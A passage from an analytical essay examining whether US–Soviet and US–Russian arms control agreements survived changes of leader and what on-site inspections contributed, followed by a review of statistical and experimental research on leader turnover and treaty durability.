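Both countries later had reasons to regret the ban. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that other countries were acquiring missiles that Russia and the United States had given up. American officials grew worried about China, which had never joined the treaty and was building many missiles in the banned range.

The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a cruise missile, the 9M729. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the US government raised the matter with Congress in 2011 and with Russia in 2013, once it was clear that the missile was ground-launched. The treaty did not limit missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Russia denied violating the treaty but went on to deploy several battalions of the missile.

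Moscow made three main complaints in return, all of which Washington rejected. The United States had installed missile-defence launchers in Romania of a type that its navy used to fire cruise missiles. It also tested its defences against target rockets that resembled banned missiles. Finally, it flew armed drones that arguably met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, an unmanned vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight.

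Russia's complaint about targets looks weak, because the treaty expressly allowed research rockets under certain conditions. Its complaint about launchers was more serious. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a ground-based launcher of the same family as those at the site in Romania. This did not prove that the site could have fired one, but it made Russia's concern seem more plausible.

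On 2 February 2019 Donald Trump's administration gave the six months' notice that the treaty required (Atomic Archive, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*), and the treaty ended on 2 August. Trump often spoke warmly of Putin, so a poor relationship between the two presidents does not obviously explain the withdrawal.

The treaty stayed in force for more than 30 years after Reagan left office and more than 27 after Gorbachev did. If the American charge is correct, Russia stopped observing the terms years before the treaty ended. Even so, both sides appear to have kept the ban for well over a decade after Gorbachev's fall.

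### Did it matter that inspections had stopped?

Inspections ended in 2001, and ten years later American officials were telling Congress about a suspected violation. The inspections would probably not have caught the 9M729 even if they had continued on the old terms.

Short-notice teams could visit only sites on the original lists, excluding former missile factories, so they could not have inspected a new missile kept at a new base. The monitors at Votkinsk would not have helped either, because they were looking for vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20 and had no right to search a smaller one carrying a cruise missile. The Americans did remain at Votkinsk under START for most of the 2000s.

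An inspector could not have told the 9M729's range by looking at it, either. The treaty allowed a country to test a ship-launched cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to shorter distances. By his account, only someone who had followed both sets of tests and knew that they involved the same missile could have detected the violation. In January 2019 Russia put a canister and a launcher on display and said that the missile's range was 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away because a display could not establish the range.

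Stronger inspections might have worked better. By 1990 negotiators were planning visits to suspicious sites that were not on any list, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990). The right to make such visits, together with data from flight tests, would have made it harder for Russia to hide the missile. But the United States detected the missile anyway, then spent about six years trying and failing to persuade Russia to give it up.

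The end of inspections may have done more damage to the handling of the dispute. The commission met 26 times in its first 13 years. An encyclopedia article copied on Knowledge (XXG) puts its thirtieth meeting in November 2016, which would mean it met only four times in the next 15 years. By that date, the United States had been pressing Russia about the missile for three years. In 1990, experts who already worked together reached Votkinsk within weeks. By 2013, nobody had carried out an INF inspection for twelve years, and there was no longer a group of officials on both sides whose daily work depended on the treaty.

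Even an active commission would have needed both governments to want to keep the ban. The dispute over the X-ray machine was easy to solve in this respect, because the Soviets had already destroyed most of their missiles and gained little by blocking it. A government that has paid to develop and deploy a new missile has much more to lose by answering questions about it honestly.

It is debatable how far Russian interests had changed. The arms control expert Pavel Podvig pointed out that, without the treaty, Europeans would have to worry about missiles near Smolensk that could reach Paris or London. The Moscow Times (2017), which quoted him, considered the ban beneficial to Russia, the United States and NATO. If so, the two governments abandoned a treaty that still served them both, and a better way of resolving disputes might have saved it. But by 2019 neither government was acting as though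 the treaty still served its interests.

The INF Treaty cannot show whether inspections would survive real hostility between the parties. Inspectors worked from 1988 to 2001, when relations were mostly better than they had been for decades, and left before relations became much worse.

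## START I after the Soviet collapse, compared with agreements without inspectors

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) lost one of its two parties before either had ratified it. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Within five months, Gorbachev had resigned, the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the Soviet weapons limited by the treaty were in four countries.

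According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, the treaty was the first to require the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce their strategic weapons, the missiles and bombers that could reach each other's territory. (SALT II would have required a small Soviet cut but never took effect.) Each side had more than 10,000 strategic warheads and seven years to come down to 6,000, as the treaty counted them.

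Most of the Soviet warheads were in Russia. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* estimates that another 1,900 were in Ukraine, 1,410 in Kazakhstan and 100 in Belarus. Ukraine's share exceeded the arsenals of Britain, France and China combined. Officers answering to Moscow still controlled the launch codes, but only the new governments could let inspectors and demolition crews onto their land.

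### Four successors for one signatory

One option was to treat Russia as the only successor, as other governments did when it took over the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council. But Russia could not promise to destroy missile silos in Ukraine. Admitting all four countries to the treaty on equal terms risked recognising three new nuclear powers.

The four countries and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol on 23 May 1992, and it avoided both problems. Under its first article, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Lisbon Protocol (1992)*, all four "shall assume the obligations" of the Soviet Union under START I. They had to work out among themselves how to meet the limits, admit inspectors and divide the costs. But only Russia would remain a nuclear power, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The other three promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states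 without nuclear weapons.

The protocol asked Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time", but set no date. Their leaders promised in separate letters to Bush to remove all nuclear weapons within seven years. The Belarusian letter, reprinted in the U.S. Department of State's *Lisbon Protocol* (1992), is dated three days before the signing.

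The treaty took another two and a half years to enter into force. The US Senate approved it on 1 October 1992 and the Belarusian parliament on 4 February 1993, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (1995). Russia's parliament approved it in November 1992, but would not let the government exchange ratification documents until the other three successors had joined the NPT. Everyone therefore had to wait for Ukraine, the last of the three to join.

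The PIR Center's *Three Years in the Making* (2024), a Russian account, contrasts Ukraine's delay with the swift accession of Belarus and Kazakhstan to the NPT. The contrast is a little unfair, since Kazakhstan joined only in February 1994. Ukraine also had more weapons to give up, to fulfill a promise made by a Soviet government that no longer existed, and Russian politicians were already disputing Ukraine's borders. In November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament approved START I with thirteen conditions. It claimed ownership of the weapons, rejected the commitment to join the NPT and offered to eliminate only 36% of the launchers and 42% of the warheads.

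In January 1994 Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, agreed on better terms. Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia and receive fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money for dismantling the missiles, and assurances about its borders. Ukraine's parliament dropped the conditions in February and voted to join the NPT in November. The five parties exchanged ratification documents in Budapest on 5 December 1994, and START I took effect.

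By then, only two of the five men who led the Lisbon signatories in May 1992 were still in power, Yeltsin and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan. Bush had left office in January 1993, Kravchuk had lost an election to Leonid Kuchma in July 1994, and Belarus had also changed leaders. Ukraine held the vote that cleared the way for the treaty four months into Kuchma's presidency.

START I therefore did not depend on the people who signed it. But Ukraine reopened the terms of the Soviet commitment, as successors can in Wolford's model of bargaining, and got more for complying. In the repeated game, the fuel and money raised Ukraine's payoff from cooperation (R). The assurances about its borders had no means of enforcement, and Russia broke them in 2014 by annexing Crimea.

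### What inspectors and money contributed

Inspections under START I began only in March 1995, so they cannot explain how the treaty survived the Soviet collapse. By then, both sides had been retiring strategic weapons for more than three years. American inspectors were already working in the successor states under the INF Treaty, which may have helped, but they had no right to count strategic warheads.

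The US Congress had already approved up to $400 million in November 1991 to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, through a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The programme later helped Ukraine destroy 176 missile silos, the last of them in 2001. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

In 1995, despite the aid, the new president of Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko, halted the withdrawal of the last 18 missiles in protest at NATO's plans to expand. He let the missiles leave the following year.

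Once inspectors arrived, they could check what satellites could not. They could choose a missile, have its nose cone taken off and confirm that it carried no more warheads than its owner had declared. A cover over the warheads hid their design. The treaty also required each side to share its missile test data, which the Soviets had encrypted in the SALT II years. By the time START I expired, the Americans had carried out more than 600 inspections and the other side more than 400.

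The parties met the final limits in December 2001, on schedule. According to NTI, the United States and Russia then kept cutting and were significantly below those limits when the treaty expired. Complying with START I therefore probably required little sacrifice from them in its last eight years.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002, a less formal agreement than START I, had no inspections of its own and relied on START I's inspectors. In November 2001 George W. Bush told Vladimir Putin that he was prepared to cut the American arsenal by two thirds without a treaty, according to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*. Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted something legally binding. The resulting treaty was so short that it resembled a joint statement.

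START I expired on 5 December 2009, nearly 18 years after Gorbachev's resignation. The next treaty took effect in February 2011. For the 14 months in between, neither country had the right to inspect the other's strategic forces, and neither seems to have taken advantage of the gap.

### New START after its inspections stopped

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Washington Examiner, *Farewell to arms control*, 2026) and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty outlasted both men's presidencies. Donald Trump left it in place during his first term, and Joe Biden and Putin extended it for five years in 2021, shortly after Biden took office.

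Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, arguing that sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. A month later, a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had also stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Moscow soon clarified that it would still announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

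Both governments said they would stay within New START's numerical limits. American officials later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. If that was the worst breach, the limits held fairly well for almost six years without inspections.

New START could be extended only once, so it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) supports Trump's decision, because Russia had been violating the treaty and Putin did not offer to restore verification.

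Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament six days after the expiry that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, warned senators that Russia might add warheads faster if the United States began expanding its arsenal. George Shultz had made much the same argument for keeping the SALT II limits.

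It is doubtful whether the United States still observes the limits. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within a week of the expiry that the navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. In July, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said Washington was not yet talking about increasing its warheads but had confirmed it was ready to use its reserve capacity, according to Vesti.ru. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) notes that Congress has also paid to reopen closed missile tubes on submarines.

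Those tubes matter because New START also capped launchers and bombers at 800, whether or not they were loaded. The last count the United States published, in 2023, was 800. If nothing has changed since, reopening one tube without retiring another launcher or bomber would put the total over the cap.

At the end of 2026 no treaty limits American or Russian strategic weapons, and the two countries are not negotiating one. On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement laid out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

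The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) is skeptical, noting that the three countries have held nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results. One small opening was that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. But these leaders agreed on no limits, even though they were on good enough terms to meet for 80 minutes.

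### The test ban that outlived Kennedy and Khrushchev

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had both pushed for it after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy died that November, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office in October 1964.

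The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty has no on-site inspections because the two sides could not agree on how many to allow. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, to check whether suspicious tremors came from secret underground tests, while the Soviets offered no more than three. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the ban. Each side could detect other kinds of tests from outside the other's territory, by sampling the air and later by satellite.

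In January 1965, three months after Khrushchev's fall, a Soviet underground explosion meant to create a reservoir threw radioactive debris into the air, and some of it drifted over Japan. The treaty forbids underground explosions that spread debris beyond a country's borders, so Washington asked for an explanation, but it did not treat the incident as a reason to leave. Some American underground tests leaked too. Neither country has deliberately tested in the atmosphere since signing.

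Khrushchev's successors had little to gain from leaving the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground until the early 1990s, so the treaty did not stop them from developing new warheads. An open violation would have been unpopular because many people feared radioactive fallout.

Ratification may also have helped. In 1958 the same three countries had stopped testing without a treaty. Khrushchev resumed testing in September 1961, less than eight months after Dwight Eisenhower, the US president when the pause began, left office. The change of president was probably not the reason, since Eisenhower had already declared in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume.

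Neither the 1958 pause in nuclear testing nor the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty had inspectors. The pause lasted less than three years, while the treaty, which the US Senate approved by 80 votes to 19, has lasted more than 63. Ratification was not the only difference between them, because the treaty also permitted underground tests, which the pause had ruled out.

### Pledges without a treaty

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992 had no shared text. They mostly concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for use in battle. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical weapons and remove those on surface ships and attack submarines. On 5 October Gorbachev made similar promises. He lost power less than three months later, and in January 1992 Yeltsin renewed the promises and added some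 of his own.

Bush and his advisers wanted to move quickly because they feared that Moscow was losing control of its weapons. The fear was reasonable, since Sokov and Potter describe a failed attempt by the Popular Front of Azerbaijan to seize some of them. Gorbachev proposed negotiating a binding treaty on tactical weapons that included verification, but the United States was not prepared to do so, and then the Soviet Union dissolved.

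The results came quickly too. The United States had withdrawn its deployed weapons by the end of 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, although it did not finish destroying them until 2003. Koch (2018) notes that the whole American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, the largest drop in so short a time.

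In December 1991 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to return all Soviet tactical nuclear weapons to Russia by July 1992, and they did. Returning the strategic weapons, which were covered by a treaty with inspectors, took four years longer. The comparison is not quite fair, because an artillery warhead is much easier to move than a missile in a silo, but it shows that governments can do a lot without inspectors when they want to.

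It is harder to establish what Russia did with the weapons. In 2004 it said it had cut the Soviet tactical stockpile by 75%, but it had never disclosed the original size. Outside estimates for 1991 range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, so a 75% cut would leave between 3,000 and about 5,400.

Six months after giving that figure, Moscow said it was no longer bound by the pledges, which a foreign ministry official called a gesture of goodwill. Sokov and Potter think Russia finished fulfilling them anyway, two or three years later. In February 2018 the ministry said, for no apparent reason, that the Initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today".

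The two countries also disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said they would move some naval weapons to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean depots far from the ships, while the Russians meant any depot run by a particular department of their defence ministry, including some at naval bases. No commission existed to settle the question. From 1997 the two sides exchanged some figures, as percentages, through a NATO-Russia council, but these exchanges ended with the Kosovo war in 1999.

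Sokov and Potter consider the Initiatives a success and credit them with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons, a deeper reduction than any treaty has achieved. But the military had little use for many of these weapons after the Cold War. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had drafted a more radical package than the one Bush announced, and civilians at the Pentagon insisted on keeping some cruise missile warheads in storage. The reductions are therefore weak evidence that unverified pledges can hold back governments that want the weapons.

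The pledges to cut tactical nuclear weapons are facing a more serious test. Putin announced in 2023 that Russia had moved tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus, three decades after Belarus gave up its Soviet ones. The US Navy plans to field a new nuclear cruise missile at sea by 2032. According to the Arms Control Association, a Senate committee's 2026 draft of the annual defence policy bill would authorise new ground-launched tactical weapons, the category that Bush promised to eliminate.

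### Does inspection explain survival?

The table below shows how many years each agreement was observed after the first of the leaders behind it left office. It includes New START, although that treaty came after the Cold War.

| Agreement | Form | Ratified? | On-site inspection | Years observed after first leader left | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Treaty | Yes | None | 63 so far (Kennedy) | Still in force |
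| ABM Treaty (1972) | Treaty | Yes | None | Nearly 28, with one admitted Soviet violation (Nixon) | US withdrew to build missile defences |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Executive agreement | Congress approved it by joint resolution | None | About 12 (Nixon) | US dropped the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations |
| Basic Principles (1972) | Declaration | No | None | Under 2, if at all (Nixon) | Faded; the sides never agreed on its meaning |
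| Incidents at Sea (1972) | Executive agreement | No | None | At least 46 (Nixon) | Status unclear since 2022 |
| SALT II (1979) | Treaty | No | None | Nearly 6, though the full Soviet cut probably never happened (Carter) | US dropped the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Treaty | Yes | 1988–2001 | 30, or fewer if the US charge against Russia is right (Reagan) | US withdrew, citing a Russian violation |
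| START I (1991) | Treaty | Yes | 1995–2009 | Nearly 18 (Gorbachev) | Expired on schedule |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (1991–92) | Parallel pledges | No | None | About 15 for the main cuts; Russian record disputed (Gorbachev) | No clear end |
| New START (2010) | Treaty | Yes | 2011–2020 | Nearly 14, the last three under Russian suspension (Medvedev) | Expired; US did not take up Putin's offer |

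The agreements with inspectors did not last longer than the others. The two that have lasted longest, the test ban and the naval agreement, never had inspectors. All the ratified treaties lasted well over a decade after the first leader left office, while the unratified agreements varied widely in how long they lasted.

These comparisons are rough, partly because START I and New START had fixed terms. Governments also ask for inspectors mainly when cheating is tempting and hard to see from outside. Treaties of that kind should be more fragile, so if they last about as long as easier ones, the inspectors may be helping. Some promises need no checking. In September 2019, Lukashenko announced that Belarus would keep observing the INF Treaty after the United States and Russia had abandoned it (Ivanova 2026). Belarus had no missiles of its own of the kind the treaty banned, and it later agreed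 to host a Russian one.

The comparison is also biased in favour of inspection, because a government that means to cheat is unlikely to let foreign officers into its missile bases. The presence of inspectors may only show that both sides already intended to comply. Consistent with this, Russia accepted inspectors when it wanted to reduce its arsenal and relations were good, and kept them out once relations had collapsed.

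A better test is to compare the same limits with and without inspectors. The Soviet Union dissolved more than three years before START I inspections began, and the treaty survived. Neither side seems to have exploited the gap between START I and New START, and New START's limits roughly held without inspections from 2020 to 2026. The INF Treaty looks like the exception, since Russia's alleged violation came after inspections ended, but those inspections would probably have missed the missile involved.

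On balance, inspections do not seem to explain why these agreements survived changes of leaders. The governments kept them mainly because they still wanted the limits or had little to gain from breaking them. This conclusion is uncertain, partly because the Americans entered the years after 2020 with detailed knowledge from a decade of New START inspections. That knowledge goes out of date slowly, so six years may be too short to show the effect of losing it.

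Inspectors probably matter more for what governments can agree to limit than for whether an agreement survives a change of leaders. Without them, the negotiators of the 1963 test ban left out underground tests, and SALT II capped launchers but not the total number of warheads. START I could limit warheads partly because inspectors could look under the missiles' nose cones.

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives cut warheads without inspectors, but they left later leaders without a reliable count. In February 2026, Liang reports, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, complained that Russia's lead in tactical weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". More than 34 years after Gorbachev's pledge, Russia has not published how many tactical weapons it has.

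## What statistics and experiments show about leader turnover

The Cold War agreements are too few and too different from one another to isolate the effect of a new leader. Researchers have looked for that effect in larger samples, from a few dozen peace deals to thousands of international agreements. Many use survival analysis, which estimates how long agreements last and what raises or lowers their *hazard*, the chance that an agreement still in force will end in the next period. The method also includes agreements still in force when a study ends, counting them as having lasted at least that long.

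### Do treaties last longer?

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared treaties with executive agreements among 7,966 US agreements signed between 1982 and 2012. He counted an agreement as over when it dropped off the State Department's annual list of treaties in force. Only 5% were treaties that had gone through the Senate. A fifth of all the agreements ended during the period.

Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. Nyarko estimates that a typical agreement had a 15% chance of ending within the period if it was a treaty and 50% if it was an executive agreement. The gap remained after he allowed for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed and that president's support in the Senate. His "typical" agreement is a defence agreement with Mexico from the Reagan years. Since only 1% of defence agreements were treaties, the 15% figure must rest largely on treaties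 on other subjects.

Nyarko's explanation is that presidents go through the trouble of a Senate vote only for promises they mean to keep. If so, the gap should be widest when a president has little support in the Senate. His coefficients imply that it was slightly wider then, with a treaty's hazard 73% below an executive agreement's when support was low and 69% below when it was high. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary, and a difference this small could easily be noise.

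Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, replied that Nyarko had left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. Most international agreements have a planned end. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on surplus American cotton and food, adjusting the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count these as four failures, although the two governments were renewing an arrangement that suited them both. Koremenos had a random sample of agreements from around the world. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term.

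This is a serious objection. START I expired on schedule after both sides had met its limits, yet it counts as a failure in Nyarko's data. But Koremenos did not rerun Nyarko's analysis with planned duration included, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain. Nyarko's control for subject matter should already remove some of the problem, because short-term deals cluster in areas such as food aid.

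Neither study tested leader turnover. Nyarko's data show which president signed an agreement, but not whether a new president played any part in ending it. They also track legal force, so they cannot include an agreement like SALT II, which both sides observed though it never took effect.

### Why states break alliances

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) avoids part of this problem by separating the ways an agreement can end. It covers 304 alliances formed between pairs of states from 1816 to 1989. In 105 cases a member violated the alliance or left early, and in 75 the members replaced it with one that had different obligations. Another 47 ended after serving their purpose, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The other 44 were still in force or had continued under a new agreement with the same obligations. The alliances that served their purpose were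 the shortest-lived on average, which supports Koremenos's point that a short agreement is not necessarily a weak one.

For each year of an alliance, Leeds and Savun compared its members' circumstances with those when the alliance formed. The table shows how much each change raised the hazard of an early end, whether by violation or renegotiation. An 88% increase means the alliance was 1.88 times as likely to end early in a given year as it would have been without the change.

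| Change since the alliance began | Increase in the hazard of an early end |
|---|---|
| A member's share of world power rose or fell by more than 10% | 88% |
| A member's political institutions changed | 53% |
| The outside threat to a member fell by more than 30% | 62% |
| A member formed a new alliance with another state | 226% |

The last figure is probably too high, as the authors say, because some states seek a new ally when they already want to leave the old one. The result for outside threats is also shaky because it is statistically significant only with the 30% cut-off.

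Ratification made no difference to the risk of violation, although members were less likely to renegotiate ratified alliances. This is hard to reconcile with Nyarko's result. His result may reflect differences in planned duration, or ratification may matter less for military alliances than for other agreements. Other provisions mattered more. Alliances that also covered non-military cooperation had a 62% lower hazard of violation, and those with a fixed term had a 168% higher hazard of renegotiation. But alliances that required close military coordination in peacetime ended in violation more often, and Leeds and Savun had no clear explanation.

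Their measure of political change is a shift of at least two points on a scale of democracy or autocracy, which a coup or a transition to elections might produce. It does not measure leader turnover, so Reagan's defeat of Carter would not count.

### New leaders and new coalitions

Later studies examined whether a new leader relies on different groups for support than the previous leader did. A new president usually keeps much the same coalition if the predecessor was from the same party, but brings in a different one if the predecessor was from the opposing party.

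Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, applied this distinction to alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. In non-democracies, a change of coalition was associated with breaking alliances before their scheduled end, but in democracies it had no effect, even though one might expect democracies to be unreliable partners because they change leaders so often.

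Mattes and Leeds later studied four areas of foreign policy between 1919 and 2018: alliances, economic sanctions, trade and voting at the United Nations. In *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (2023), an interview about their book, Mattes said that policy changed more in all four areas when a new leader had a different coalition from the previous leader's, although for sanctions the pattern appears only if the United States is left out. Democracies were at least as stable as other states except in trade, where a new coalition brought changes in democracies too.

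Mattes offers two reasons for this stability. Democratic leaders need the support of a large part of the population, so the coalitions of successive leaders overlap. Legislatures, courts and officials also hinder leaders who want a sharp change. When South Africa's government wanted to leave the International Criminal Court, for instance, a court ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the country is still a member. Mattes worries that these constraints may not last. Political polarisation makes centrist voters less influential and can lead a new government to undo its predecessor's work just for the sake of undoing it. A democracy that slides towards autocracy also excludes some voters and weakens the institutions that restrain its leaders.

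Research on international disputes has similar findings. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a change of leader in an autocracy greatly raises the risk of a dispute at the World Trade Organization, while a change in a democracy does not and may lower it. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, which uses the same coalition data as Mattes and Leeds, reports that long-running rivalries are much more likely to end after a change in the coalition behind one of the leaders. *A certain gamble* (2023) disputes this kind of finding, arguing that earlier studies often confused new leaders or coalitions with deeper reforms of the state, and that only the reforms should end a rivalry.

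The Cold War agreements fit the coalition theory only partly. Brezhnev's three successors all came from the party that had backed him, and they broadly kept to his limits, as the theory would predict. But Republican presidents signed the ABM Treaty, the SALT I Interim Agreement and the INF Treaty, and later Republican presidents abandoned all three, while the Democrats in between kept them. Each president who abandoned an agreement had succeeded a Democrat, so his arrival would count as a change of coalition in the studies, even though a president from his own party had signed the agreement.

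#### Joining treaties

A change in the leader's supporting coalition also seems to affect whether a state joins a treaty. Böhmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, studied multilateral treaties since the Cold War whose ratification the outgoing leader had plausibly supported. Countries were less likely to ratify when the successor relied on different social groups.

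The new leader's politics may also matter. In *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties*, Vignoli and Onderco (2024) used all available ratification records for multilateral treaties deposited with the UN secretary-general since 1945. They found that countries with left-wing leaders generally ratified faster than those with right-wing leaders.

Neither result shows that new leaders withdraw from treaties their countries have already joined. Not ratifying a treaty is easier than leaving one, because it requires no action.

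#### Carrying out peace agreements

*Leadership Changes and Civil War Peace Agreements* (2023) is closer to the question of durability because it measures how much of an agreement governments carried out. It covers 34 agreements in 31 countries from 1989 to 2015. Each agreement gets an annual score out of 100 based on how far the parties have implemented each provision, and the average is 66. The study counts leaders as insiders if they belong to any party that signed the agreement, including former rebels, and as outsiders otherwise.

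Agreements scored about 3.4 points higher under insiders than under outsiders, after allowing for the leader's age and tenure, the type of conflict, the level of democracy and other factors. This difference is small, about a sixth of the standard deviation of the scores. In the same models, scores are about 36 points higher at the highest possible level of electoral democracy than at the lowest.

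The study's main example is the Philippines, where President Fidel Ramos signed an agreement with the Moro National Liberation Front in 1996. His successor, Joseph Estrada, closed a presidential office that Ramos had set up in the region and launched a military campaign. The campaign was against a different rebel group, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, so it is weaker evidence about the 1996 agreement than it first appears. Implementation improved again under Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, who came from Ramos's political camp.

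The result also depends heavily on how "insider" is defined. When Nelson Mandela replaced F. W. de Klerk in South Africa in 1994, power passed to the other side in the conflict. The usual coding would treat Mandela as an outsider, but here he is an insider because his party had signed the deal. The result may therefore mean only that parties which accepted an agreement are more willing to carry it out. Even so, it suggests that an agreement is safer when the likely successors have signed it too.

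The study's findings on democracy also differ from those of the alliance research. In democracies, the advantage of insiders was 15 points by one measure and 26 by another, though the 26-point figure comes from only six countries. In non-democracies, the advantage was not statistically significant. Perhaps countries that have just ended a civil war lack the strong courts and legislatures that keep policy stable in older democracies, and elections there can bring a party that opposed the deal to power.

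### When a mediator loses its leader

Coalition studies are mainly about interests. Research on mediators is more relevant to personal trust, because mediators depend on both sides believing what they say. *How mediator leadership transitions influence mediation effectiveness* (Mehrl and Böhmelt, 2021) examines what happened when a mediating country changed its leader during mediation. It covers civil wars between 1946 and 2017, including 251 instances of mediation.

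Wars in which this happened ended at about half the rate of other mediated wars. Mehrl and Böhmelt estimate that 35% of them would still be going after 20 years, compared with 15% of the others. Mediators do not choose wars at random, and once the researchers allowed for that, the wars ended 38% more slowly. The effect seemed to weaken over time, as one would expect if the new leader was gradually building trust.

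Norway's mediation in Sri Lanka shows how this might work. When Norway's government changed in 2001, its envoy, Erik Solheim, kept his post but became less involved, and the new foreign minister was sceptical of the whole effort. The Norwegians needed months to rebuild their rapport with the chief negotiator for the rebels, the Tamil Tigers.

Besides lost trust, shifts in policy could explain the effect. It was stronger when the mediating country was more democratic and its leader relied on a broader coalition, and Mehrl and Böhmelt had thought that policy might shift more in such countries. The wars that are hardest to end are also the most likely to outlast a mediator's term, which could produce some of the same pattern. Even if lost trust is the reason, mediation is mostly about reaching an agreement rather than keeping one.

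### Does a reputation belong to the leader or the country?

Experiments can change the leader while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible with historical data. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth ran two such experiments with American adults recruited online.

In the first experiment, 1,804 people read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied four facts: whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether A had the same leader during those disputes, how much control that leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down this time. Later, 95% could recall at least three of the four facts, a sign that they had been paying attention.

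On average, participants put the chance that A would stand firm at 80% if it had done so before and 35% if it had not. Much of this 45-point effect survived a change of leader. When A's leader had complete control of foreign policy, past behaviour shifted the estimate by 51 points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if there was a new one, so a little over half of the effect stayed with the country. When the leader had very little control, about two thirds of it did.

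The second experiment used a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran, with Iran's past behaviour as the variable. The overall effect was smaller, at 34 points. Keeping the same leader added 11 points if he had a lot of influence over policy and 5 if he had little. (The paper also gives an effect of 38 points under a new leader, which is hard to reconcile with an overall average of 34.)

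The results support the researchers' theory that people attach a reputation to whoever makes the decisions. If governments reason the same way, a change of leader should unsettle an agreement more when the partner is run by one dominant person, which agrees with the alliance research on non-democracies. In these experiments, most of a leader's bad record outlasted his time in office. This finding partly answers a question left open by the models of leader-specific punishment, which assume that the record leaves with him.

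The experiments are limited as evidence about treaties. They tested a reputation for standing firm in a dispute, which is different from a reputation for keeping promises. The participants were members of the public paid about a dollar, not officials with classified intelligence and years of experience with the other side. Renshon and colleagues expect officials to distinguish more carefully between leader and country, but they did not test any officials.

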